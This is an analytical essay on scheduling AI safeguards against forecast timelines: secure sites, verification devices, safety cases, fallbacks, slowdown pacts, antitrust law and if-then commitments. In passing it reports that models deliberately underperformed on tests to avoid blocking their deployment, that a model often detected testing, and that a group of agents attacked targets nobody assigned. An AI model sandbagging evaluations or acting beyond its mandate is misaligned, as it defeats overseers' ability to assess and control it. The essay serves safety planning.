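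Others who have looked at the same evidence expect later dates. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who fear an AI takeover think such extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months.

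In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the underlying trend, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. In data on how OpenAI's staff use AI, the length of task that models complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than short-timeline forecasts imply. This is a serious objection to forecasts that extrapolate from test scores, but it applies less clearly to Anthropic, the only company in METR's report, because Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI.

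Forecasts by larger groups range more widely. In late October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were 3 September 2027 for the first weakly general AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first general one. A year earlier, the median for Anthony's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 17 October 2027. By July 2026, it was 23 August 2028, according to Metaculus' own list. The median therefore moved ten months later and then nearly a year earlier.

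The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), reports a much later date than all of these. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey sets a demanding standard: AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Past accuracy gives some reason to discount the late date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experts had expected too little, superforecasters even less, and the heads of AI companies slightly too much. But 18 months is a short test for a forecast that reaches to 2050.

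### Secure sites against the calendar

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months. If it meets that goal and a developer acts at once, the developer could have a working SL5 site between mid-2028 (if the option exists at the start of 2028) and mid-2030 (if it comes at the end of 2029).

| Forecast | Median or expected date | An SL5 site would be |
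|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Some time in 2027 | six months to three and a half years late |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 | ten months to almost three years late |
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | on time to two years late |
| Automated coder, Lifland, April 2026 | Mid-2030 | two years early to just in time |
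| First general AI, Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 | four months to over two years early |
| General AI, Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | 2050 | about 20 years early |

The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is a better guide to the security deadline than the arrival of weakly general AI. A weakly general AI might not be worth a top-priority spying operation, but a superhuman AI researcher certainly would be. Thiergart and colleagues describe a developer approaching fully automated AI research as a primary user of SL5. The deadline should fall somewhat before the superhuman AI researcher arrives, because the developer needs the site while it trains the model.

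Under the April forecasts, the plan could still work, but only just. The site would open roughly on time at best by Kokotajlo's median, and just in time at worst by Lifland's. A site that opens on a forecast's median date has only an even chance of being early enough. In August, Halstead estimated that a site opening in mid-2030 had at least a 60 per cent chance of coming after the automated coder if companies went at full speed. Under the November forecasts, the site would be late even in the best case.

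Other chains are in a similar position. A verification system for detailed rules takes perhaps one to five years of serious effort, so governments that started at the end of 2026 would have one between the end of 2027 and the end of 2031. Amodei's 2027 goal for interpretability doesn't include the time needed to learn how often such tools miss hidden aims. If the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, probably none of the three safeguards will be fully in place. As the shared-deadline calculation shows, three separate efforts would have given little protection against this because they all face the same deadline.

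### What an unfinished plan still protects

With a deadline of 36 months, the plan loses its three safeguards as designed but still offers some weaker protection. At month 36 in the network, the authority has just approved the site, and the developer could move the weights in first and let the researchers follow. The governments signed their agreement at month 30, so inspectors may already enter data centres, count chips and question staff while technicians install the devices. The interpretability methods have been ready for a year, and the developer can use them in audits without a complete safety case. A deadline of 24 months leaves much less protection, because there is no signed agreement and no building.

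A half-finished safeguard works less well against people who look for the gap than against accidents. If only half of the declared data centres have devices, a government that intends to cheat will use the other half, so the devices would give much less than half the protection unless inspectors covered the rest. They might still catch about half of the accidental breaches, such as a company carelessly exceeding a limit. The same is true of an unfinished secure site, because a determined spy will look for the part of the research that has not yet moved.

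Some safeguards can start without waiting for the long chains of dependent steps. By published estimates, a developer could reach SL3 in six to 12 months and isolate its test networks sooner. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify some agreements, such as those to share knowledge about AI risks or specialised chips, if the state sharing them can accept the risk of misuse. These agreements would not limit what anyone builds. Agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies would be more useful if AI arrived early, but the researchers think states cannot verify them today and say only "maybe" about whether they could in five years.

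An early deadline also affects some steps more than others. With a deadline of 36 months, interpretability still has six months of slack, so paying to speed it up would waste money. The deadline interrupts whatever is under way when it arrives, which need not be the slowest step. At month 36, technicians are installing devices, which takes 12 months, although developing the devices took 18. The slowest step is still the most likely to be interrupted if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point. In the site's 45-month chain, such a deadline would interrupt the 24-month building work about 53 per cent of the time.

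Slow safeguards can still be worth starting even if a forecast puts advanced AI early. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and also if it fails when things take longer. If a developer started a secure site at the end of 2026 and it took two to four years, the site would open between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. That would be too late for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but probably in time for the date Metaculus forecasts for the first general AI. A developer that settled for SL3 because 2027 looked too close would still have only SL3 in 2030.

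## Ways to recover a plan that no longer fits

The nine-step network misses a 36-month deadline by nine months and a 24-month deadline by 21. Its planner can shorten steps, overlap them, replace them with quicker but weaker ones, or try to postpone the deadline. Some of these remedies save no time if the planner applies them to the wrong step.

### Paying for speed

Crashing a step means spending more to shorten it. This brings the end of the plan forward only if the step is on the critical path, and only until another chain becomes the longest. Suppose builders working in shifts cut the construction of the secure site from 24 months to 18. The site's chain would end at month 39, but the verification chain would still end at month 42, so the developer would pay to shorten construction by six months and the plan would finish only three months earlier. To meet a 36-month deadline, the planner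 would have to cut nine months in total from the site's chain and six from the verification chain.

Extra people can also slow the work down. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop to train newcomers, and a bigger team spends more time keeping its members informed. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling a team from five to ten raises the number of pairs from ten to 45. Brooks admitted that his rule was an oversimplification. It applies better to work that is hard to divide, such as designing a monitoring device, than to work that is easy to divide, such as counting chips in ten data centres at once.

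Anthropic's recent delay is partly an attempt at crashing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November 2026 to January. In pre-training, a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge dataset. Dozens of engineers moved from improving Anthropic's models to safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are following them. If Brooks is right, the newcomers may add little during a delay of about six weeks, but they should be useful afterwards.

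### AI as extra labour

AI agents avoid some of the difficulties Brooks described, because a developer can copy a trained agent instead of training each newcomer. If agents tripled the speed of the network's two research steps, developing the verification devices would take six months instead of 18, and developing interpretability methods would take eight months instead of 24.

| | Original network | Research three times as fast |
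|---|---|---|
| Interpretability methods ready | Month 24 | Month 8 |
| Verification devices installed | Month 42 | Month 30 |
| Safety case accepted | Month 45 | Month 45 |
| Plan ends | Month 45 | Month 45 |

The plan still ends at month 45, because the safety case depends on the secure site, which takes as long to build as before. Even instant research would not change that. But the verification chain now has 15 months of slack instead of three, so spending on faster construction can shorten the plan by more. Cutting the building work to 18 months would bring the end forward to month 39.

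Tripling is probably optimistic. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for each day worked by its human researchers. That figure measures only labour, and experiments also have to wait for chips. The AI Futures Project's November estimate put overall progress at 1.7 times the historical rate. At that speed, the verification chain would end between months 34 and 35. Research on hidden aims might gain less, since agents do best when they have a clear score to improve.

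No comparable measurement seems to exist for construction or negotiation. AI could plausibly help with the 12 months of design and ordering, which lie on the critical path, but faster thinking cannot shorten a queue for gas turbines or chips. Negotiators could use AI to draft clauses or search for loopholes overnight, but their governments would still have to decide what to accept from a rival they distrust, which probably takes up most of the 12 months of negotiation.

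AI labour can also bring the deadline forward. Suppose capable AI is 60 months away at today's pace, so the original plan fits with 15 months to spare. If agents tripled the speed of every kind of AI research, the deadline would move to month 20 and the plan would be 25 months late. The real shift would be smaller because developers also need more chips and data centres, which agents cannot build. Still, a planner who counts on AI to speed up the safeguards has to apply a similar speed-up to the deadline, unless somebody directs the extra labour towards safety.

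The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25 per cent, on safety research and to publish the results. Regulators would not have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety, because a company that passed off other research as safety work would have to share it with its competitors. But companies may keep their newest algorithms out of published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to their best models.

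### Overlapping steps

Fast-tracking does little harm if the early work is easy to discard. In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop covid-19 vaccines. Companies usually wait for trial results before manufacturing a vaccine in quantity, but the programme paid them to begin while the trials were running. It committed more than $10 billion and backed six vaccines. Regulators authorised two of them that December.

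Some of the money bought little for Americans. AstraZeneca's contract was worth up to $1.2 billion, but US regulators never authorised its vaccine. Sanofi and GSK had a contract for up to $2.1 billion and had to reformulate their vaccine after it produced a weak response in older people. But the trials were full-sized, so a failed vaccine wasted doses without harming the public. Some delays remained despite the early start. By the end of January 2021, according to GAO, the manufacturers of the two authorised vaccines had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to supply by the end of March.

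The F-35 fighter shows what happens when early work is hard to discard. The Pentagon began buying production aircraft in 2007, while developmental flight testing went on until 2018. Testers kept finding faults in a design that the factory was already building, so mechanics had to modify aircraft that the armed forces already owned. In 2013 GAO reported that this rework would cost an estimated $1.7 billion or so. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, had called the early production "acquisition malpractice". The rework was a small part of a programme that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it grew with every aircraft bought before the tests ended. The Pentagon approved full-rate production only in March 2024, after the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft.

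The overlaps open to the planner of the nine-step network differ in the same way.

| Work started early | If the missing result turns out badly | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate while engineers develop the devices | Diplomats redraft some clauses | Warp Speed |
| Manufacture devices during the joint tests | The developer scraps or alters cheap devices | Warp Speed |
| Build the site before its design is complete | Builders reopen shielded walls | F-35 |
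| Move research in before the site is approved | A thief keeps what he has copied | Neither |
| Train the next model before reviewers accept the safety case | The model already exists and may do harm | Neither |

Money repairs the damage in the first three rows, but not in the last two. Warp Speed manufactured the vaccine during the trials but did not give it to the public until the results were in, so it is a poor argument for training a model while its safety case is unfinished.

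Even a suitable overlap may save less time than it seems to. If negotiations started at month 9 instead of 18, they would end nine months earlier, but technicians would then be waiting for the joint tests, so the verification chain would end at month 39, only three months earlier.

For the site, suppose that builders start six months before the design is complete, with a 40 per cent chance of a design change that adds ten months of rework. If the design doesn't change, the site's chain ends at month 39 and the plan ends at month 42, when the devices are ready. If it does change, the plan ends at month 49. The average is month 44.8, hardly better than waiting. Adding the earlier negotiations brings the average down to month 43, but a design change would still push the end to month 49.

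### A repair for 24 months

Neither crashing nor overlapping comes close to saving 21 months, so a planner with a 24-month deadline has to use fallbacks, which are weaker substitutes that can be ready sooner. In the repaired network below, inspectors and declarations replace the devices, a refitted site replaces a new one, and the safety case rests on the system's lack of dangerous abilities instead of its alignment. The durations are again illustrative.

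| Step | Duration | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw up declarations and inspection procedures | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negotiate the agreement | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Send in the inspectors | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Design the refit of an existing site | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Refit the site | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Move sensitive research in | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Write and review the safety case | 6 | 18 | 24 |

The plan now ends exactly at month 24. The inspectors have three months to spare, but the site and the safety case have none, so the developer has to start immediately. If the refit overran by 40 per cent, the median overrun for the nuclear projects in the Oxford study, the plan would end almost five months late.

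Each substitute protects less than the original. Inspections expose more of both sides' secrets than devices would and may still miss a small hidden project. A site that a developer can refit in a year will probably reach SL3 at best, which would not stop a determined state. The safety case still has to wait for the site, because a thief could train a stolen model further and give it the abilities the developer claims it lacks.

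The new safety case also lapses at the deadline, when a system that succeeds at dangerous tasks arrives. Until then, a developer could rely on it to keep using its existing systems, but not to go further. OpenAI can no longer use the argument for Astra's cyber abilities, though it may still apply to other dangers, such as running an AI laboratory without people.

In practice the case may fail earlier, because reviewers have to be sure that a system which fails a test is unable to pass it. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly after the models worked out that a high score would keep them from being deployed. Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. Developers can respond by training the model on the dangerous task and checking whether its score jumps. Once they doubt that this would reveal everything the model can do, they need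 another kind of case, even if the model has never shown a dangerous ability.

A cap on the ability of AI systems would keep the argument available for longer. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company favours tracking progress towards such limits with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI plans to publish its own figures despite their commercial value. But perplexity measures general ability, so a model could stay within such a limit and still be unusually good at one dangerous task.

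A 36-month deadline requires fewer concessions. If the plan used inspectors and a refitted site but kept the original interpretability work, reviewers could accept a safety case based on alignment at month 30. If AI labour also tripled the speed of research, technicians could install the verification devices by month 30 too, and only the site would be weaker than planned. Faster research saved no time in the original network, but it does save time once a fallback takes the long construction job off the critical path.

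### Several routes at once

Warp Speed also spread its risk by using three different technologies for its six vaccines, so a flaw in one technology would not have ended the whole programme. A transition plan can similarly develop interpretability, debate and containment at the same time, in the hope that at least one will support a safety case by the deadline.

Whether splitting effort among several routes is better than putting it all into one depends on how much each route's chance of success falls when it gets less. For example, one route might have a 60 per cent chance of success with the whole budget, and the alternative might be to divide that budget equally among three independent routes.

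| Chance of success for each route with a third of the budget | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 35 per cent | 73 per cent |

Research often belongs near the bottom of the table, because the tenth researcher on an idea usually adds less than the first. Construction is closer to the top, since three sites that are each a third built protect nothing. A sensible plan might therefore spread its research across several ideas and concentrate its construction on fewer sites. Spreading the research costs less than it did for vaccines in one respect, because the early stages need no factories. But experts in AI security and verification are scarce, and moving them between six small teams would take up much of their time.

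The routes must also depend on different conditions. Two interpretability methods that both read a model's internal words could fail for the same reason. An agreement enforced by inspectors and a company's containment measures have less in common. At least one route should be quick, since the slow ones would all fail if the deadline came early.

Trying out an option takes far fewer resources than adopting it. The AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government pilot all of its proposals for slowing AI development, although it advises against adopting two of them together. A government could then switch quickly to another option if its preferred one failed.

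### Postponing the deadline

An agreement to slow AI development is the only remedy that helps every chain at once. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for preparations in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*), but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and points out that they did not ask for a slowdown yet. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for one, which in critical-path terms means starting a predecessor early.

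Two months later, Dario Amodei (2026) called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a group of agents could attack targets nobody had given them. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

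His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. The steps may overlap, and Anthropic committed itself to the first without waiting for anyone else.

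*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes one of the limits, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts work on alignment and security. Critics quoted in the same article think the plan is too weak, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

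Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is six model generations away and each generation takes four months, which gives a 24-month deadline. A 14-day wait before each generation would add less than three months. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months and move the deadline to between months 36 and 42, but the original plan would still miss it by at least three months. These are rough upper limits, because developers could continue their research with older models during each wait.

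Other designs would slow development more. The AI Futures Project suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training. The government could also require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, which would leave them less for research but still earn them money. Raising that requirement to 100 per cent would amount to a pause. The project's forecasters think the US government could impose such rules today with almost no preparation, although preparation would make them cheaper and more effective.

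Their preferred design would cap the risk itself, at roughly a one per cent chance of catastrophe per month for each company, as judged by independent assessors. It would slow development most when the danger was greatest, but it would be the hardest design to run, because companies would press the assessors for low estimates and a hostile government could use the judgements against a company it disliked. 80,000 Hours sees a similar problem with rules that stop a developer only when its model fails a safety test. These rules cause no unnecessary delay, but they are only as good as the tests, and a dangerous model already exists by the time it fails one.

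Voluntary restraint is the fastest option to begin, but the hardest for others to believe. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay to investors in October, before it presented one as an example to the industry. The commentary accepts that the company probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Competitors have little reason to follow a delay they cannot check, and a pause sets a company back further as AI does more of the research. A rival whose agents run day and night might gain several months' progress during a one-month pause.

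### The antitrust problem

American companies that agreed to slow down together might break the law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that courts could treat a coordinated pause as one of these.

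Arguing that an agreement between AI companies improves safety might not protect it under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected the defence because the law assumes that competition is good, and an industry may not argue that competition would be too dangerous in its case. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards AI, whose worst risks fall mostly on people outside any transaction, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in litigation to find out.

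The legal risk grows as the pause becomes more effective. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it runs little risk, but it also achieves little. A pause that works needs commitments, notices to competitors, checks and penalties, and each would help prove in court that the companies had made a forbidden agreement. Companies could instead sign separate contracts with a common auditor who decides when to pause. This would be easier to defend, though a failed test at one company would still hold back another's product.

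By 20 September 2026, eight days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that some coordination might need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The allegation is unproven, and publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from entering into a contract.

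AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The phrase comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects large companies want regulation and an exemption to keep out smaller ones. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes other current and former officials who think existing law already allows genuine cooperation on safety.

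The officials and the companies are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. Sharing a warning about a security flaw resembles the exchange of technical cybersecurity information that US regulators approved in 2014. Agreeing on when to train or release a model is a different matter, and the 2014 statement does not settle whether it is lawful. The law firm Holland & Knight points out that a court would look very differently on companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables. Such joint research could speed up the interpretability step, but it would not move the deadline.

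In Felstead's view, a law requiring every developer to slow down would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Legislation must therefore come before any coordinated slowdown that needs binding terms. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones.

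State laws might be a quicker substitute. The AI Futures Project thinks states could plausibly enforce some of its proposals. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. The federal government also has some power already. Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. These measures limited access to finished models but did not stop the companies from training new ones.

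### Whether the remedy is circular

A slowdown is supposed to give engineers time to finish verification technology, but the slowdown may itself need verification. If it does, the plan has another circular dependency.

A slowdown within the United States avoids this loop. The AI Futures Project expects embedded auditors, backed by government enforcement, to be enough, because a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres to deceive them. Strong penalties and interviews with whistleblowers might be enough alone. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and banks have long had resident supervisors, so such checking does not depend on new devices.

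An international slowdown that allowed some training and forbade the rest would be circular in the original network. The forecasters think such a slowdown needs stronger checks, such as network taps, because a government could tamper with chips or run a hidden project. Technicians do not finish installing those devices until month 42, so the slowdown would start too late to rescue a plan whose deadline is month 36.

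The planner can break the loop by starting with the domestic slowdown. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would gain about a year at most. American companies are only about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods, so China might need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. An extra year would move a 36-month deadline to month 48, leaving time for the verified agreement to be in place by month 42 and the whole plan to finish at month 45.

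A 24-month deadline would move only to month 36, so the governments would also need the cruder agreement from the repaired network, which inspectors can enforce from month 21. That agreement would have to hold only for the nine months from month 36 to month 45, while builders, technicians and reviewers completed the original plan. If the governments had prepared nothing, they might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time, which would be expensive but much easier to check than a data centre running both permitted and forbidden work.

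This sequence still depends on both governments agreeing to the second stage, and a domestic slowdown could make that harder. China might slow down too, as the forecasters hope, or use the year to catch up. They think the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, but it would then have used up the time it had to spare and would still have no agreement.

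## Latest start dates and tests of readiness

Inspectors and a refitted site can replace the slower safeguards only if somebody starts on them early enough. The last possible month is easy to calculate:

latest start = deadline − time still needed

A step's latest start date is the deadline minus the length of the longest chain from that step to the end of the plan. In the repaired network, refitting a site, moving the research in and reviewing the safety case take 24 months in total, so with a 36-month deadline the refit must start by month 12. The inspection route takes 21 months and must start by month 15. The table gives the latest starting month for each route, using the same illustrative durations.

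| Route | Months needed | Deadline 60 | Deadline 48 | Deadline 36 | Deadline 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New secure site, then safety case | 45 | 15 | 3 | too late | too late |
| Verification devices, then agreement | 42 | 18 | 6 | too late | too late |
| Refitted site, then safety case | 24 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Inspectors, then agreement | 21 | 39 | 27 | 15 | 3 |

These dates do not allow for delays. If the 12-month refit overran by 40 per cent, as the median nuclear project did, a developer with a 36-month deadline would have to start it by around month 7. If the board needed three months to approve the money, staff would have to request it by around month 4.

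Suppose a planner expects a 60-month deadline, follows the original plan, and learns at month 12 that the deadline is month 24. The refit needs 24 months and the inspectors need 21, so neither fallback can be ready in the 12 months left. The architects have just finished designing the new site, and their work might save the three months of design for the refit, but 21 months of work would remain.

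A fallback is useful only if the warning comes earlier than the time needed to prepare it, and recent warnings have been short. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their estimate for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, the end of which was less than 14 months away. A company that began work on SL3 that day would finish between May and November 2027, by RAND's estimate. Planners therefore have to start preparing fallbacks before they know whether they will need them.

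### The cost of a false alarm

Some of those fallbacks will turn out to be unnecessary. A planner can still justify starting one if

p × b > c

where *p* is the chance that the deadline comes early enough to need the fallback, *b* is the harm it would then prevent, and *c* is its cost. If a refit cost $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm (both illustrative), it would be worth starting at any chance above 10 per cent. Nobody can put a reliable figure on the harm, but the planner clearly doesn't have to think an early deadline likely, only likely enough.

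The refit would also compete with the new site for security specialists, and if that delayed the new site by three months, the original plan would end at month 48 instead of 45. Inspectors would see secrets that the devices were meant to protect, and a government can't undo that disclosure if the alarm proves false. Officials who have paid for two unnecessary emergencies may refuse to pay for a third.

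But a false alarm wastes only part of the work. A developer can use the refitted site until the better one opens, and two governments that have inspected each other's data centres have less to negotiate when the devices arrive.

The early steps also need few resources. Designing the refit takes three months and drafting the inspection procedures takes six, and neither requires builders or a treaty. With both finished in advance, the site would need 21 more months and the inspectors 15. The planner with a 36-month deadline could then put off hiring builders until month 15 and opening negotiations until month 21, though somebody would have to keep the drafts up to date in the meantime. A planner who learns at month 12 that the deadline is month 24 would still run out of time for both. If the deadline were month 27, the inspectors could be ready but the site could not.

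### Starting on a sign of capability

A planner can start a step when AI systems show a particular observable ability, called a capability trigger. A calendar date is a poor signal for starting because the forecasts keep changing.

The trigger has to come well before the dangerous ability. Suppose a site must be secure by the time a model can complete a month-long research project (about 160 working hours) alone, and the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months. The refit route takes 24 months, or six doublings, so the developer must start when models can manage tasks of 160 / 2<sup>6</sup> = 2.5 hours. A model like that would probably not alarm anyone, so the spending would be hard to defend.

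If the doubling time rose to six months after the trigger, the developer would have 36 months instead of 24. If it fell to three months, the dangerous model would arrive after 18 months, six months before the site was ready. A capability trigger therefore handles a slow start well but doesn't protect against acceleration once work has begun. If AI is speeding up its own development, the trigger should be lower still.

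Signs that outsiders can measure are also hard to find. OpenAI favours perplexity, but its published figures come from internal code, so nobody else can check them. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

Tests of specific abilities become outdated as models improve. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, describes how METR spent months building research tasks that take skilled people about eight hours. Models already did about as well on them as those people did in their first two hours. Painter suggests that triggers may have to rely on other evidence, such as how much a company uses AI in its own research, or reports of incidents. Incidents are harder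 to dispute than test scores, but they allow a response only after something has gone wrong.

Testing also adds to the lead time. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models existed by the time such studies ended. Starting work when testers can no longer rule out an ability is therefore safer than waiting until they confirm it. Anthropic did this with its biological safeguards, as did OpenAI when it tightened security around Astra in August.

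### What counts as ready

Developers and governments will be tempted to call a safeguard ready when the deadline arrives, so they should agree beforehand on what "ready" means. In the nine-step network, each safeguard's main step already ends with a result that an outsider can judge. The table lists that result, the weaker claim that might replace it, and when to repeat the test.

| Safeguard | Claim that is hard to check | Result an outsider can judge | When to repeat the test |
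|---|---|---|---|
| Verification device | It works reliably in trials | Engineers from both states tried to fool it and failed | After a design change or a new kind of attack |
| Secure site | The company built it to the required standard | An outside authority inspected and accredited it | After building work or new equipment |
| Safety case | The company's tests found no serious problem | An independent reviewer saw the evidence and accepted the case | For each new model, or when an old one gets more access |

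The reviewer must be free to say no. Acceptance means little if a developer can try several reviewers and publish only the favourable opinion, so the developer should name the reviewer before the work starts and publish the opinion even if it is a rejection. Acceptance also means little if the two governments choose engineers who are under orders to approve the device.

A test also needs a pass mark set before anyone sees the results. Painter points out that a company can describe its testing as an exploratory look at what a model can do, which commits it to nothing. To show that a model lacks an ability, testers must give it increasingly hard tasks until it fails, then argue that the failures set an upper limit on its ability. Painter also worries that companies could publish long evaluations that no qualified outsider reads.

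### Signs of a plan in trouble

A plan can miss its latest start dates while every progress report looks healthy. One common sign is a step that stays 90 per cent finished. Engineers developing a verification device, for example, might say they are 90 per cent done at both month 16 and month 20. People tend to judge the percentage by the effort already spent, but the last part of a step may be the hardest. It is better to ask each month how many months remain. If the answer is always two, the step is getting no closer to completion.

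Another sign is slack disappearing on unwatched chains. In the original nine-step network, the interpretability researchers could finish 15 months late and the device engineers three months late, and the plan would still end at month 45. A report that gave only the end date would show no change, even though all three chains would now be critical and a further month's delay on any of them would delay the plan. Managers should therefore report the slack left on every chain.

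Planners may also drop a dependency to keep a date. If builders fell behind on the secure site, planners might revise the plan to let reviewers approve the safety case before the research had moved there. This could be reasonable, but the new version should record it as a decision and name whoever accepted the risk of theft. Someone who compared only the dates in the two versions would not notice the missing dependency.

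A less visible change is to keep the step but weaken the test for completing it. For example, a company might let its own security chief approve the site, as the SL5 draft allows. The safeguard then seems to be finished on time, although nobody independent has checked it.

### If-then commitments

Several AI companies have published if-then commitments that tie safeguards to capabilities. If a model has a given capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay development or deployment if necessary to have them ready, according to an early description quoted by a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky. METR proposed the idea in early 2023 with the help of advisers including Paul Christiano. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to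 Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Painter likes these commitments because they don't require people to agree about when dangerous AI will arrive. Those who think it is far away should expect the conditions never to apply, and if they are wrong, the company has already worked out what to do. He has also seen companies hire more people for security and safety once managers understood that this work could become the "rate-limiting step" in building better models, and so might be on their critical path.

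The commitments are much harder to write when they require extreme security. Painter mentions developers with fewer than 30 employees, one of which feared that meeting the requirements might mean stopping all research and assigning the whole team to security. A company whose AI can automate AI research may need protection against states, or arguments about control and alignment that might not be technically possible yet. Once AI does the research, other dangerous abilities are also difficult to rule out, because the models may improve too quickly for anyone to say what they cannot do.

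A company that waits for a dangerous capability to appear before it starts on a safeguard has to stop development until the safeguard is ready. That is believable for safeguards that take a few months, but SL5 for research probably takes two to four years, and it is hard to imagine a company stopping for that long while its competitors continue. A commitment to SL5 therefore needs a trigger that comes years before the capability that makes SL5 necessary.

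Most commitments also leave developers a way out. Painter thinks developers will quite likely feel pressure to cross their own red lines because someone else is crossing them. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI wrote into its framework in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Painter mainly wants a company in this position to admit that it no longer manages the risk adequately, instead of pretending that it does. The red lines could still be useful then, because a government could impose them on everyone.

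### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

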